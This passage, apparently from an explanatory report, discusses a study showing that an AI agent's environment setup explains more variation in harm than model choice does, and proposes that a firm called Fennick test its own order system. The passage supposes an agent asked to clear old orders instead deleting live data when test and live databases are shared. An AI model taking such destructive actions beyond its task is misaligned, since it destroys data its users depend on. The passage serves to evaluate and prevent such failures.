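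The study found that differences between rebuilds explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. Part of the 75% may come from how each rebuild was written. Even so, Fennick would probably learn more from testing its own set-up than from comparing models' average scores. It could copy its order system, fill it with invented customers and ask the agent to clear out old orders, with the live and test databases shared in one version and separate in the other. If the shared version led to a deletion 25% of the time, there would be a 94% chance of seeing at least one deletion in ten runs.
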